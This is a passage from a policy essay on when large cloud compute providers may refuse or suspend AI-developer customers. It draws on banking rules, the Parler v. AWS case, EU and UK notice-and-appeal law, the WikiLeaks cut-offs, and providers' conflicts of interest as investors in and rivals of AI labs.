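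Providers could look for jobs split among them by comparing encrypted customer lists, as Heim and Egan proposed. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allows, and providers would be wise to wait for it. Competitors who know each other's customers and sales can more easily divide up the market, and if they agree not to serve someone, a court may regard this as an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that joint refusals are not always automatically illegal, but it was more suspicious of companies that have market power or control something their rivals need to compete. Hyperscalers that rent chips to rival AI developers fit that description.

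Sharing can also turn one provider's mistake into a blacklist. Suppose five providers each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest applicant, and their mistakes are independent. If they decide separately, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If a single flag is enough for all of them to refuse, the chance is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

British banks already share records of suspected fraud through a non-profit organisation called Cifas. A record can stay in its database for six years, and people who have one often struggle to open an account anywhere.

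It would be safer for providers to report how much computing their largest customers use to a public agency. The agency could add up the computing used by companies with the same owner and contact the providers only if the total crossed a threshold. Competitors would not see each other's customer lists, and nobody would circulate an accusation. The agency would learn a good deal about which companies were developing AI, so the law would have to limit what else it could do with the data. The agency would still need the providers to identify the owners correctly.

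### Airlines and DNA suppliers

Heim and colleagues mention another possible model, airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding for specified violations. In the US, the government checks passengers' names against its own watch lists and tells the airline whom not to carry. The airline doesn't have to work out why anyone is travelling. This approach suits compute providers well when a customer is already on an official list, and it leaves the decision with an authority that can explain it. It doesn't help them assess applicants who aren't on any list.

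Companies that make DNA to order look like a closer match than banks. They sell a research input that is usually harmless but occasionally very dangerous, and most of their customers say they are doing research. Many of these companies compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. They can do this because they know from the order what they are making. A cloud provider learns nothing about a customer's model from an order for 4,000 chips, and reading the customer's code to find out would break the promise of confidentiality that the cloud business depends on. Providers could screen more like DNA companies do if customers could one day reliably prove what they had run without revealing the rest.

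### What providers can take from banks

Banks' checks on identity and ownership carry over best to compute providers. A compute provider can check its largest customers more thoroughly than a bank can, and it has excellent records of how much each customer uses. Thresholds need more changes. The government would have to revise them regularly and apply them to the total computing a single owner rents from all providers. Monitoring for suspicious purposes carries over badly, because computing records contain little evidence of purpose. No version of the bank model would cover a developer that runs its models in its own data centres unless the government inspected the developer itself.

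Compute providers could report suspicious customers as banks do, but the US would first have to build a system for receiving the reports. Kraakman distinguished "whistleblowers", who alert the authorities, from "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, and "chaperones", who supervise clients through a long relationship. A bank that suspects a customer can act mainly as a whistleblower, because it can file a report and leave the rest to investigators. A compute provider can send a tip to the FBI or BIS, but no agency gathers such tips into one database, and the provider has less protection than a bank if the customer sues. It is therefore more likely to act as a bouncer, even when its evidence is only strong enough to justify a report.

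## Notice, reasons and appeal for a refused customer

Suppose the applicant for 4,000 chips is honest. Its investor likes privacy, its small drug-research models did work badly, and in the sixth week it switched to one large training run without telling anyone. The provider notices the change in the servers' traffic, remembers the trouble over ownership, and suspends the account.

### What the customer loses

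By then the applicant has spent about $8 million on computing (42 days at $192,000 a day). Most of what it bought is saved copies of a half-trained model on the provider's storage. If it regains access within days, it loses only those days, but if the provider deletes the files, it has to pay for the six weeks again. AWS's standard agreement makes customers responsible for their own backups, but a young company in a hurry may not have paid to store several terabytes elsewhere.

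A customer that already sells a service starts losing money and users as soon as it is suspended, and some of those users will not come back. Founders have to explain the suspension to investors whether or not their company has started selling, and they may not know the reason themselves.

An applicant refused at the outset usually loses a few weeks, much less than a customer whose work and data the provider already holds. The applicant therefore has a weaker claim to an elaborate procedure.

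### What a fair procedure would contain

The US Constitution guarantees due process only against the government, but the Supreme Court's reasoning about it is a useful guide for companies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required officials to hold a hearing before stopping someone's welfare payments, since a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. By the same reasoning, a provider should check more before interrupting a live service than before pausing a training job.

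The customer needs notice of what the provider is switching off, when this takes effect, and whom to contact. It also needs reasons specific enough to disprove. For example, the provider could write, "All 500 of your servers have exchanged data in one pattern since Monday, and you told us you would train many small models." The customer can answer that with its training logs, but it has nothing specific to disprove if the provider writes only "You have violated our terms."

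Someone with the power to restore the service must then read the reply. The reviewer should not be a salesperson whose bonus depends on the account, or the person who made the decision, since that person will tend to defend it. A deadline for the review matters most after a suspension, because a provider that never finishes its review has in effect closed the account. The customer should be able to recover its data whatever the outcome, unless the law forbids it, and should receive compensation if the provider was wrong.

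### What an American contract gives

US customers have few rights to notice, reasons or an appeal beyond those in their contracts. Under AWS's agreement, a notice of termination need only give a date. AWS gives customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function of a service, but it can terminate a single customer's agreement with 30 days' notice. It promises to tell customers when the law or an official order compels it to disclose their content, unless telling them would be illegal. It doesn't promise to tell them if it closes their account because an official asked it to. The clauses on suspension and termination don't provide for a hearing or an appeal.

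The best-known court case about such a contract is *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had run on AWS since 2018. According to the court, AWS said it had repeatedly complained to Parler about posts that encouraged violence and had received no adequate response. Parler replied that AWS had seemed willing to cooperate and even to expand the relationship. After supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, new users joined Parler in large numbers, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that had "potentially encouraged violence".

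On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day, which left Parler hardly any time to respond to the final decision. AWS gave as its reasons that Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms and posed a risk to public safety. In court, AWS described the suspension as a "last resort", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

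Parler went offline that night and sued AWS the next morning. It asked for an injunction ordering AWS to restore service while the case continued. Judge Barbara Rothstein considered three claims.

Parler's first claim was that AWS had conspired with Twitter to suppress a competitor, in breach of antitrust law. Parler offered no evidence that the two companies had acted together. It also complained that AWS hadn't suspended Twitter, but AWS didn't yet host Twitter's main service.

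Parler's second claim was breach of contract, based on a clause that gave either side 30 days to remedy a material breach. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend a customer, including for breach. Parler had not denied being in breach. Its third claim, that AWS had improperly interfered with its business relationships, failed largely because AWS appeared to be exercising its rights under the contract.

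Parler said it faced "extinction". The judge accepted that its injuries might be irreparable but did not decide whether they were. She noted Parler's concession that money could make up for much of the harm, and rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. She refused the injunction on 21 January without finally deciding any of the claims.

A court may refuse to restore a customer's service because damages would be enough, even when the contract limits those damages. AWS's current contract, for example, excludes lost profits and caps other damages. The customer could win its case two years after losing service and still recover only a fraction of its loss.

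PYMNTS's *Parler drops antitrust suit against Amazon* says Parler came back online in mid-February with a small host called SkySilk, after at least six large providers had reportedly rejected it. Public Citizen's *District Court Denies Request for Injunction Compelling Amazon to Host Parler* describes Parler's argument that AWS's refusal had made it toxic to other hosts. That is hard to prove, since those hosts could read the news and judge Parler for themselves. Hosts would have no such information about the applicant, so the fact that a large provider had cut it off would count for more.

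On 2 March Parler withdrew the federal case and filed a new one in a Washington state court, with fifteen claims under state and local law. Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state* quotes Parler's argument that it had needed 30 days "either to cure or find another host". Amazon moved the case to federal court minutes before Parler formally served it with the papers. On 30 September, more than eight months after the suspension, that court's *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc et al* (2021) sent the case back to state court, which settled only which court should hear the dispute. The decision depended on Parler's ownership, which the judge traced through a company and a family trust to a trustee in Delaware.

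AWS's terms have since become a little milder. A breach must now be *material* to justify a suspension, and a suspension no longer automatically lets AWS terminate the account immediately. A customer like Parler could still go offline overnight, but it might have a month to fix the breach before losing its account.

The Parler case is also a poor guide to refusals based on red flags about a customer's computing. The posts on Parler were public, so the company knew exactly what AWS objected to and could have answered. If a provider suspends a customer over its network traffic or a hidden owner, the customer may have no idea what it is suspected of.

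### What European law adds

European customers have more procedural rights, but few of these rights are well suited to chip rental. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, treats cloud computing as a form of hosting. When a hosting company suspends or ends a service because information the customer provided is illegal or breaks the company's terms, it must send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts, identify the law or contract term, disclose any use of automated tools in the decision, and explain how to seek redress.

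A provider that closes an account over stolen files in its storage would therefore owe the customer an explanation. If the reason is an undisclosed shareholder or a pattern of power use, the provider can argue that it owes none, because it isn't objecting to information the customer stored. The customer can't use the Act's system of internal complaints and independent dispute bodies either, because it covers only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public.

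A 2019 EU regulation generally requires platforms to give a business 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its account, and requires most platforms to handle complaints. But it covers services through which businesses reach consumers, such as app stores, so it doesn't apply to contracts for raw computing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital law.

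The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud contracts, but its switching rights are designed for customers who choose to leave. The provider can require at most two months' notice. The customer then normally has 30 days to move and at least 30 more to retrieve its data, and from January 2027 the old provider may not charge for the switch.

Another article of the Data Act deals with unfair terms that one business imposes on another. It presumes a term unfair if the term allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, or prevents the other business from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after termination. This could help a refused customer retrieve its stored files. The article less clearly covers a clause on suspending access to chips, because it concerns terms about data. It also excludes terms that the customer was able to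 influence, and a customer that rents 4,000 chips has usually negotiated its contract.

### Account closures in Britain

British law now gives bank customers something closer to the full procedure. In June 2023 the politician Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for Brexit, announced that his bank was closing his accounts. He used data-protection law to obtain internal papers from the bank, Coutts, which serves wealthy customers and belongs to NatWest. The papers gave commercial reasons for the closure but also discussed at length whether his views fitted the bank's values. NatWest's chief executive resigned that July after admitting that she had discussed his banking with a BBC journalist. A law firm hired by NatWest found the closure lawful and mainly commercial, but criticised how the bank had treated him.

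A company probably couldn't have obtained those papers in the same way. Heim and colleagues note that European data-protection law protects individuals' personal data and typically puts fewer constraints on data about companies.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, published a review of account closures in September 2023 (Taylor Wessing, 2025). TLT's *UK strengthen protections against debanking* traces the eventual rules to several high-profile closures and a government policy statement that October. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a bank must give at least 90 days' notice before ending an open-ended contract that began on or after 28 April 2026. The minimum for older contracts is two months. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them.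 It must also say how to complain to the bank and, if the customer is eligible, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that settles such disputes but is generally not open to large companies.

The exceptions are broad. A bank doesn't have to send this notice if it cannot complete its due diligence on the customer, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is using the account in connection with a serious crime, or if the regulator or a minister orders the closure. If the customer threatened staff or got the account by giving false information, the bank can close the account without 90 days' notice but must still explain why without delay. Other legal duties override the notice requirements where they conflict, so a bank doesn't have to break the ban on tipping off to give reasons.

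A British bank that couldn't establish who owned our applicant would therefore not have to give it notice or an explanation. The British rules mostly help customers whom a bank drops for commercial or reputational reasons, as Coutts dropped Farage. Most customers whom compute providers would refuse on suspicion fall under the exceptions. A provider that copied the rules unchanged might therefore say nothing to a customer it wrongly suspected of a crime, while giving its fullest explanations to customers it refused only because they were unprofitable.

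### Challenging a government listing

When a provider refuses a customer who is wrongly on an official list, only the government can correct the mistake. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests. The company usually learns of its listing from the Federal Register, which gives a brief reason.

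The company can then ask in writing for removal and submit evidence. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it. The export regulations allow no further appeal within the agency, and court review is limited, as it is for the remote access rule.

The phone maker Xiaomi had more success in court challenging its place on another list. In January 2021 the Defense Department named it as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge blocked the measure in March, finding the evidence weak. The department had relied partly on an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese government, and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. In May the department agreed to drop the listing. Its evidence was about as ambiguous as a typical red flag, and this became known only because the government had to defend the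 listing before a judge.

A provider shouldn't have to investigate whether a listing is justified, but it should check that the customer is the company listed and tell the customer which list it relied on.

### How much to tell the customer

Giving reasons for a refusal can help a guilty customer as well as an honest one. A front company that learns its provider noticed payments from Shenzhen will pay from somewhere else next time. If investigators are watching the account, an explanation may also ruin their case.

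A provider can avoid much of the difficulty by explaining what it found but not how it found it. "We still have no proof of who owns you" tells the applicant nothing new, because the applicant knows what it has withheld. The sentence about the 500 servers reveals that the provider monitors network traffic, but the contract should have disclosed that already. An honest customer doesn't need to know the exact level at which the software raises a flag, or which employee or rival company sent in a tip.

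US courts have divided evidence in a similar way. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence.

Sometimes a provider can't disclose any of its evidence to the customer. British courts handle secret evidence with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for a person but may not discuss it with them. A provider could let an outside arbitrator examine its evidence. This is an imperfect substitute for an answer from the customer, because the arbitrator may not know innocent explanations that the customer could give, for example that a suspicious payment from Shenzhen came from the founder's aunt.

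Compute providers have more freedom than banks to explain a refusal. They face no general ban on tipping off customers, although a court can order them to keep a particular investigation secret.

### A procedure graded by urgency

A workable procedure would give less notice to customers who could do more harm during the notice period. The periods below are illustrative, but they are short enough to end before a 90-day contract does. The British notice period of 90 days would let a customer on such a contract finish its work.

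| Situation | First step | When the customer gets reasons | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm, such as an attack on a hospital | Suspend the machines involved | At the time of suspension | By a person within 24 hours |
| A legal ban on the service | Stop the service | At once, unless the law forbids it | Check within 3 days that it is the right customer |
| An unresolved suspicion | Ask, and block large transfers if necessary | With the question | Answer due in 3 days, decision within 10 |
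| A breach or commercial closure without danger | Give 30 days' notice | With the notice | Before the account closes |

If a customer under suspicion doesn't answer within three days, the provider could pause the customer's job but keep the chips reserved for it until the review ends. A large customer should be able to take the final decision to an outside arbitrator. The provider would keep the customer's files for at least 30 days after the decision and let the customer retrieve them, unless a law or court order prevents this.

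A provider that wrongly suspended a customer would refund the fees and pay for the computing needed to redo any lost work. It would owe lost profits only if it had acted recklessly or ignored the procedure, because they are harder to estimate and could be enormous.

### The mistaken flag and the front company

This process would barely harm the honest applicant. On Monday the provider asks about the traffic and blocks large transfers. On Tuesday the applicant sends its training logs and admits that it should have reported the change of plan. A reviewer clears it on Thursday, and the job keeps running throughout. If the provider had suspended the account for those three days instead, the idle chips would have wasted $576,000.

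Urgent cases are harder on the applicant. Suppose a thief steals an employee's login and uses four of the applicant's servers to attack a hospital. The provider rightly shuts those four down at two in the morning. If its software shuts down all 500, the applicant could lose a full day of computing, worth $192,000, before a person reviews the case. The provider should refund the applicant for the 496 servers it had no reason to stop, but not for the other four.

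If the applicant is a front for a company in Shenzhen, letting it keep computing during a ten-day review would give the company 960,000 chip-hours, about a third of what DeepSeek reported for training V3. Pausing its access after three days would limit that to 288,000, or about a tenth.

It is harder to stop the front from taking its finished work. A model the size of V3 takes up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under ten minutes, so the provider has to block large transfers before it sends its question. Even that may be too late, because the front could have backed up its work elsewhere every night for six weeks, as careful customers do.

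When the review ends, the front company will ask for its files. The provider has no obvious right to keep them, and the remote access rule removed the one control on exporting model weights that might have justified keeping them. The provider could alert BIS during the ten days so that officials have time to seek a court order. If they don't seek one, the front company leaves with a partly trained model. A fair procedure allows this loss, but it results mostly from the provider's decision to accept a customer whose owner it had never properly verified.

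### The provider's case

Providers have reasonable objections to such duties. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, two lawyers disagree about how much sympathy Parler deserved. One thought the ruling on the contract "felt unfair", since AWS could use a breach to get around the 30 days, and doubted that AWS treated all its customers alike. Goldman was more worried about AWS. Once it knew people were using its servers to incite violence, it faced legal and reputational risks. The federal law that shields online services from most claims over users' content doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges. A compute provider that knows of an attack is in a similar position, which is why the procedure lets it act first in an emergency.

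Goldman also blamed Parler for relying on a single supplier for a critical service. Using more than one supplier is good advice for a website, but it is much less practical for a training run, which usually needs its chips in one place. Few start-ups could pay for an idle second cluster, but they can at least keep their saved models with another company.

Compensation could become expensive. In the earlier example of automatic flags, a provider would suspend 26 innocent customers for each offender. If all 26 were as large as the applicant and lost three days, the refunds would come to about $15 million. A provider might stop looking for offenders to avoid that bill, but it could also avoid nearly all of it by asking questions before suspending anyone. The cost would therefore fall mainly on providers that suspend customers before questioning them, which is the practice that does the most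 damage to honest customers.

The hardest objection to answer is that if ending a contract becomes slow and costly, providers will be pickier about whom they accept, and a four-month-old company with a private investor will be among the first they turn away. British law partly deals with this problem for basic bank accounts. A bank that gives reasons for refusing an application must make them specific enough to understand, unless that would be unlawful, and must tell the applicant about the ombudsman. Basic accounts are meant to be available to nearly everyone, whereas nobody is entitled to 4,000 AI chips, so a lighter duty would be enough for compute. If a missing document is the only obstacle, the provider should tell the applicant which one.

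## Who may decide to refuse

The applicant for 4,000 chips can object that the decision was never the provider's to make, even if the provider followed a fair procedure and got every fact right. A florist wouldn't face this objection, because a customer who is turned away can buy flowers next door. But five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a developer that all five refuse may not find another supplier in time, so their right to refuse needs a stronger defence.

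### Ownership

The simplest argument for letting a provider refuse customers is that it owns the chips. It paid for them and will lose money if nobody rents them, and a business is ordinarily free to choose its customers. This freedom also has some moral weight, since engineers who object to a surveillance project shouldn't have to keep its servers running.

A provider's freedom to refuse customers is easiest to defend when they can go elsewhere. English and American courts required innkeepers to serve any traveller who could pay, because a traveller turned away at night might be stranded. Customers refused by a small GPU cloud can usually find another provider, but those with the largest orders may have few alternatives to a hyperscaler. Ownership of the hardware would also permit a provider to drop a customer because the two companies' founders had quarrelled. It can therefore show that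 a refusal was permitted, but it gives no reason to think the refusal was right.

### Delegation by law

A provider that enforces a law can appeal to the legislature's authority instead. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between three parties: a regulator, the target whose behaviour it wants to control, and an intermediary that helps, for example by providing expertise or monitoring the target. Under the remote access rule, BIS is the regulator, Chinese developers are the targets, and chip sellers and data centres are the intermediaries. The intermediaries have information about customers that BIS lacks, and they can leave BIS to defend the policy.

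This defence covers only what the law requires. If the applicant's chips are in Virginia, no law requires the provider to refuse the applicant. If they are in Malaysia, the defence depends on BIS's authority, which is disputed.

Delegation also has a more general weakness. *Enriching the RIT framework* emphasises that intermediaries have their own goals and that it matters who selects them and how. Compute providers are in this position because they own the chips, not because anyone selected them for their judgement.

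A government that relied on a few hyperscalers to enforce its AI rules might find them as hard to replace as credit rating agencies have been. US regulators wrote the agencies' ratings into rules about which bonds banks and funds could hold, although the issuers of those bonds paid the agencies' fees. The agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, but they still dominate the market.

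The model is not limited to the state, since companies can also make rules (AAPSS, 2017). In the case of Unit 8200, Microsoft wrote the terms, investigated the breach and imposed the penalty. This may count as regulation, but nobody had delegated that role to Microsoft.

### A duty not to assist serious harm

Microsoft's decision is easier to defend on the principle that nobody should knowingly help with a serious wrong, even if the law or a contract permits it. The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) apply this idea to companies. Under them, a company should avoid contributing to abuses and try to prevent those directly linked to its services. If it can't prevent them, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that doing so might cause.

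A provider's responsibility depends heavily on how much it knows. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued social-media companies because Islamic State used their services. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack by offering the group the same service they offered everyone else. Similarly, a provider that only wonders who owns its customer is not yet helping anyone do wrong, though its doubts give it a duty to ask questions, and perhaps a duty to refuse if the possible harm is grave enough. But if it knows its machines are attacking a hospital and leaves them on, it is helping the attacker.

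The strongest objection is that companies would decide for themselves what counts as serious harm, often quickly and under pressure, as Amazon did in 2010.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, and several newspapers began releasing classified cables from US embassies. According to Common Dreams (2010), WikiLeaks had apparently moved its site from a Swedish host to Amazon's cloud to withstand attacks that flooded it with traffic. Kyiv Post's *Amazon blocks out WikiLeaks, but denies US pressure* reports that on 30 November, staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, questioned Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks. Amazon removed the material on 1 December.

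Amazon denied that the inquiry had prompted its decision. Its statement, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), said that WikiLeaks did not own or control the rights to the cables and could not credibly have redacted 250,000 documents carefully enough to protect innocent people. Boing Boing replied that works of the US government have no copyright. The second reason was more serious, but Benkler's *WikiLeaks and the PROTECT-IP Act* (2011) reports that WikiLeaks and its partners had published only a few hundred cables, in redacted form, by the end of December. It adds that the Pentagon's formal assessments of earlier WikiLeaks releases suggested that the predicted harm had not occurred.

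Other companies followed within days. PayPal stopped processing donations on 4 December, and MasterCard and Visa soon did the same. PayPal cited a State Department letter, which Benkler reads as implying, without stating, that WikiLeaks had broken the law. No legal order compelled any of these companies to act, and Benkler argues that under the First Amendment no court would have issued one.

Crooked Timber's *State Power and the Response to Wikileaks* (2010) describes such companies as "points of control", through which a state can govern many people by influencing a few firms. It expresses "no doubt" that political pressure moved Amazon. Benkler's argument is more worrying because it is more careful. He accepts the administration's denial that it threatened anyone behind the scenes, but argues that public accusations were enough because the companies were free to refuse service for almost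 any reason. The government got a result that the Constitution would not have let it seek in court.

Losing Amazon's servers did WikiLeaks little damage. It moved its site to France and then Sweden, and volunteers set up thousands of copies. Losing payment services apparently cost it 80% to 90% of its revenue in the first two months, because few other companies could provide them. A large AI developer would have similar trouble replacing its compute provider.

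### Pressure from officials

Like the Fourth Amendment, the First restricts only the government, so it bound Senator Lieberman and the State Department but not Amazon. Unlike the state, a private company can't jail people or take their property. It also has rights of its own, which a court might violate by forcing it to carry someone else's speech. The main exception to the government-only rule is when officials use a company to do what they may not do themselves.

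The Supreme Court considered that exception twice in 2024. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, sent banks and insurers guidance letters about the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, the letters referred to a "social backlash" against such groups and praised companies that had cut ties with the NRA. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to treat an insurer's unrelated violations more leniently if it stopped covering gun groups.

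All nine justices held that Vullo had violated the First Amendment if these allegations were true, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official may criticise a customer and try to persuade companies to drop it, but her conduct must not be such that, in context, it "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" to punish or suppress speech, according to the ruling, as quoted by Reason. An appeals court still dismissed the case in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

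The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how difficult such claims are to prove. Federal officials had repeatedly urged social-media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections, and the White House had publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law. The Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, a sufficient stake in the outcome to sue, and did not decide whether the officials' conduct was coercion. The plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted their posts. But some platforms had started restricting such posts before the officials contacted them, and the platforms often relied on their own judgement. *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (Sperry, 2024) concludes that the ruling made indirect censorship much harder to challenge.

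Threats are therefore unlawful, but a customer may never be able to prove that a threat caused its cut-off, because a provider with terms as broad as AWS's can nearly always cite a reason of its own. Both rulings also concern speech. If an official pressures a provider to refuse an applicant because it may have a Chinese owner, the applicant would have to show that training a model is protected speech or that the official violated some other right.

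### The fight over bank accounts

In 2013, under President Obama, the Justice Department launched Operation Choke Point, sending subpoenas to banks and payment processors that it suspected of handling money for fraudulent merchants. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had published a list of merchants associated with "high-risk activity" that included gun dealers and payday lenders alongside Ponzi schemes. Supporters of the programme said banks had ignored clear signs that some lenders were taking money from customers' accounts without permission. Republicans saw it as an attempt to deny banking services to lawful businesses that the administration disliked. The Justice Department declared the programme over in 2017, after President Trump took office.

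The left has similar complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said in 2025 that Trump was right to see a real problem, and pointed to banks that dropped Muslim customers and people with criminal records. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes the NRA on guns but represented it before the Supreme Court, fearing that officials elsewhere would use Vullo's methods against groups on the ACLU's own side.

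In his August 2025 order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", President Trump told regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, because the term was vague enough for examiners to use against almost any unpopular customer. He also told them to find banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking" and take action against them. The order is a reasonable answer to Choke Point, but it also gives officials a new way to pressure banks, this time to keep customers.

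It does not cover compute providers. If it did, its standard of individual, objective and risk-based decisions would still let a provider refuse the applicant because the applicant's owner was undisclosed. A provider would find it harder to refuse a lawful AI laboratory because it disliked the laboratory's politics or thought all large models too dangerous.

### Neutral infrastructure

A more radical answer would take away most of the provider's choice. Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Digital-rights groups make a related case for the internet. After the WikiLeaks affair, Common Dreams carried their argument that online speech is only as strong as the weakest company it depends on. A speaker needs a host, a domain name and a way to receive payments, and the supplier of any one of these can silence the speaker. For this reason,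 Balkinization (2011) treats WikiLeaks as a story about "the infrastructure of free expression".

Most defenders of neutrality accept exceptions. They generally expect companies to obey valid court orders and to protect their own networks. The US net-neutrality rules of 2015, since repealed, protected only lawful content and allowed internet providers "reasonable network management". Telephone companies have had a narrower exception since 1961. A company must disconnect a customer's line, after giving the customer reasonable notice, if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer is using the line for illegal gambling. The company is not liable for complying, and the customer can ask a court to restore the service.

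Neutrality is a good rule against refusals based on opinion, but it fits compute less well because chips are scarce. A telephone company can connect one more caller at almost no cost, but a provider whose 4,000 free chips are enough for only one of three applicants has to refuse the other two, and a duty to serve everyone is no help in choosing between them. The danger also differs, because WikiLeaks could have published its cables from any server, whereas a developer may be unable to build a dangerous model without a large cluster. If a provider had to serve the applicant until a court ruled otherwise, a front company could finish its ninety days of computing before the first hearing.

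### Investors, landlords and rivals

A further problem is that compute providers, unlike most telephone companies, own parts of some customers and compete with others. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court papers reported in early 2025, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Later fundraising has probably changed these shares. In February 2026 Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which gave it a stake in two rival developers.

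A provider that finds a red flag in the usage of a company it partly owns has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation. If the customer is a rival, the provider is tempted to reject a good one. Even an investigation that clears the rival could be useful to the provider, which would learn when the rival trains its models and on how many chips.

SpaceX has incentives both to refuse competitors and to keep them as customers. It develops the chatbot Grok, and *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it added the start-up Reflection AI to the competitors that rent its data centres. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before SpaceX became its compute provider, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Anthropic reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month, which gives SpaceX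 a good reason to overlook a red flag. But OODA Loop reports that either side may end the Reflection contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX could therefore drop Reflection without alleging any misconduct, and a red flag would mainly let it act faster and look better doing so.

Heim and colleagues expected oversight by providers to have a limited effect on competition because it would apply to so few customers. That is reassuring for ordinary businesses, but the customers affected would be the leading AI developers, which are the providers' partners and rivals.

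### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX in 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a company's refusal to serve a competitor. The dispute concerned access to AI models rather than rented chips. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered its users OpenAI's models. SpaceX bought the company to compete with coding tools such as OpenAI's Codex, according to Fortune (2026).

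On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November and would not supply future models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. A change-of-control clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

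These grounds were specific, and one rested on sworn testimony, but they also supported a decision that would weaken a competitor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned access to models into a way to compete, though programmers could still have used supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain the reversal or detail the protections.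 It repeats speculation that OpenAI wanted revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing to OpenAI.

The threat may have worked, with OpenAI getting the safeguards it had wanted since August, or OpenAI may have exaggerated its fears to get a better deal. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which without seeing the terms. That is tolerable in a commercial dispute, but if a compute provider claimed that a rival's training run endangered the public, the public would need to know whether the danger had passed or the provider had accepted money to ignore it.

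### Holding the decision-maker to account

A legislature could list the grounds on which very large providers may refuse or cut off very large customers, such as unpaid bills, a legal ban, an attack in progress, or failure to prove ownership. The list would bar providers from openly refusing customers over politics or rivalry. It would do less to stop refusals with a hidden motive, because a provider that wants to drop a rival can usually cite a missing document. Small providers could keep their ordinary freedom to refuse customers, since their customers have alternatives.

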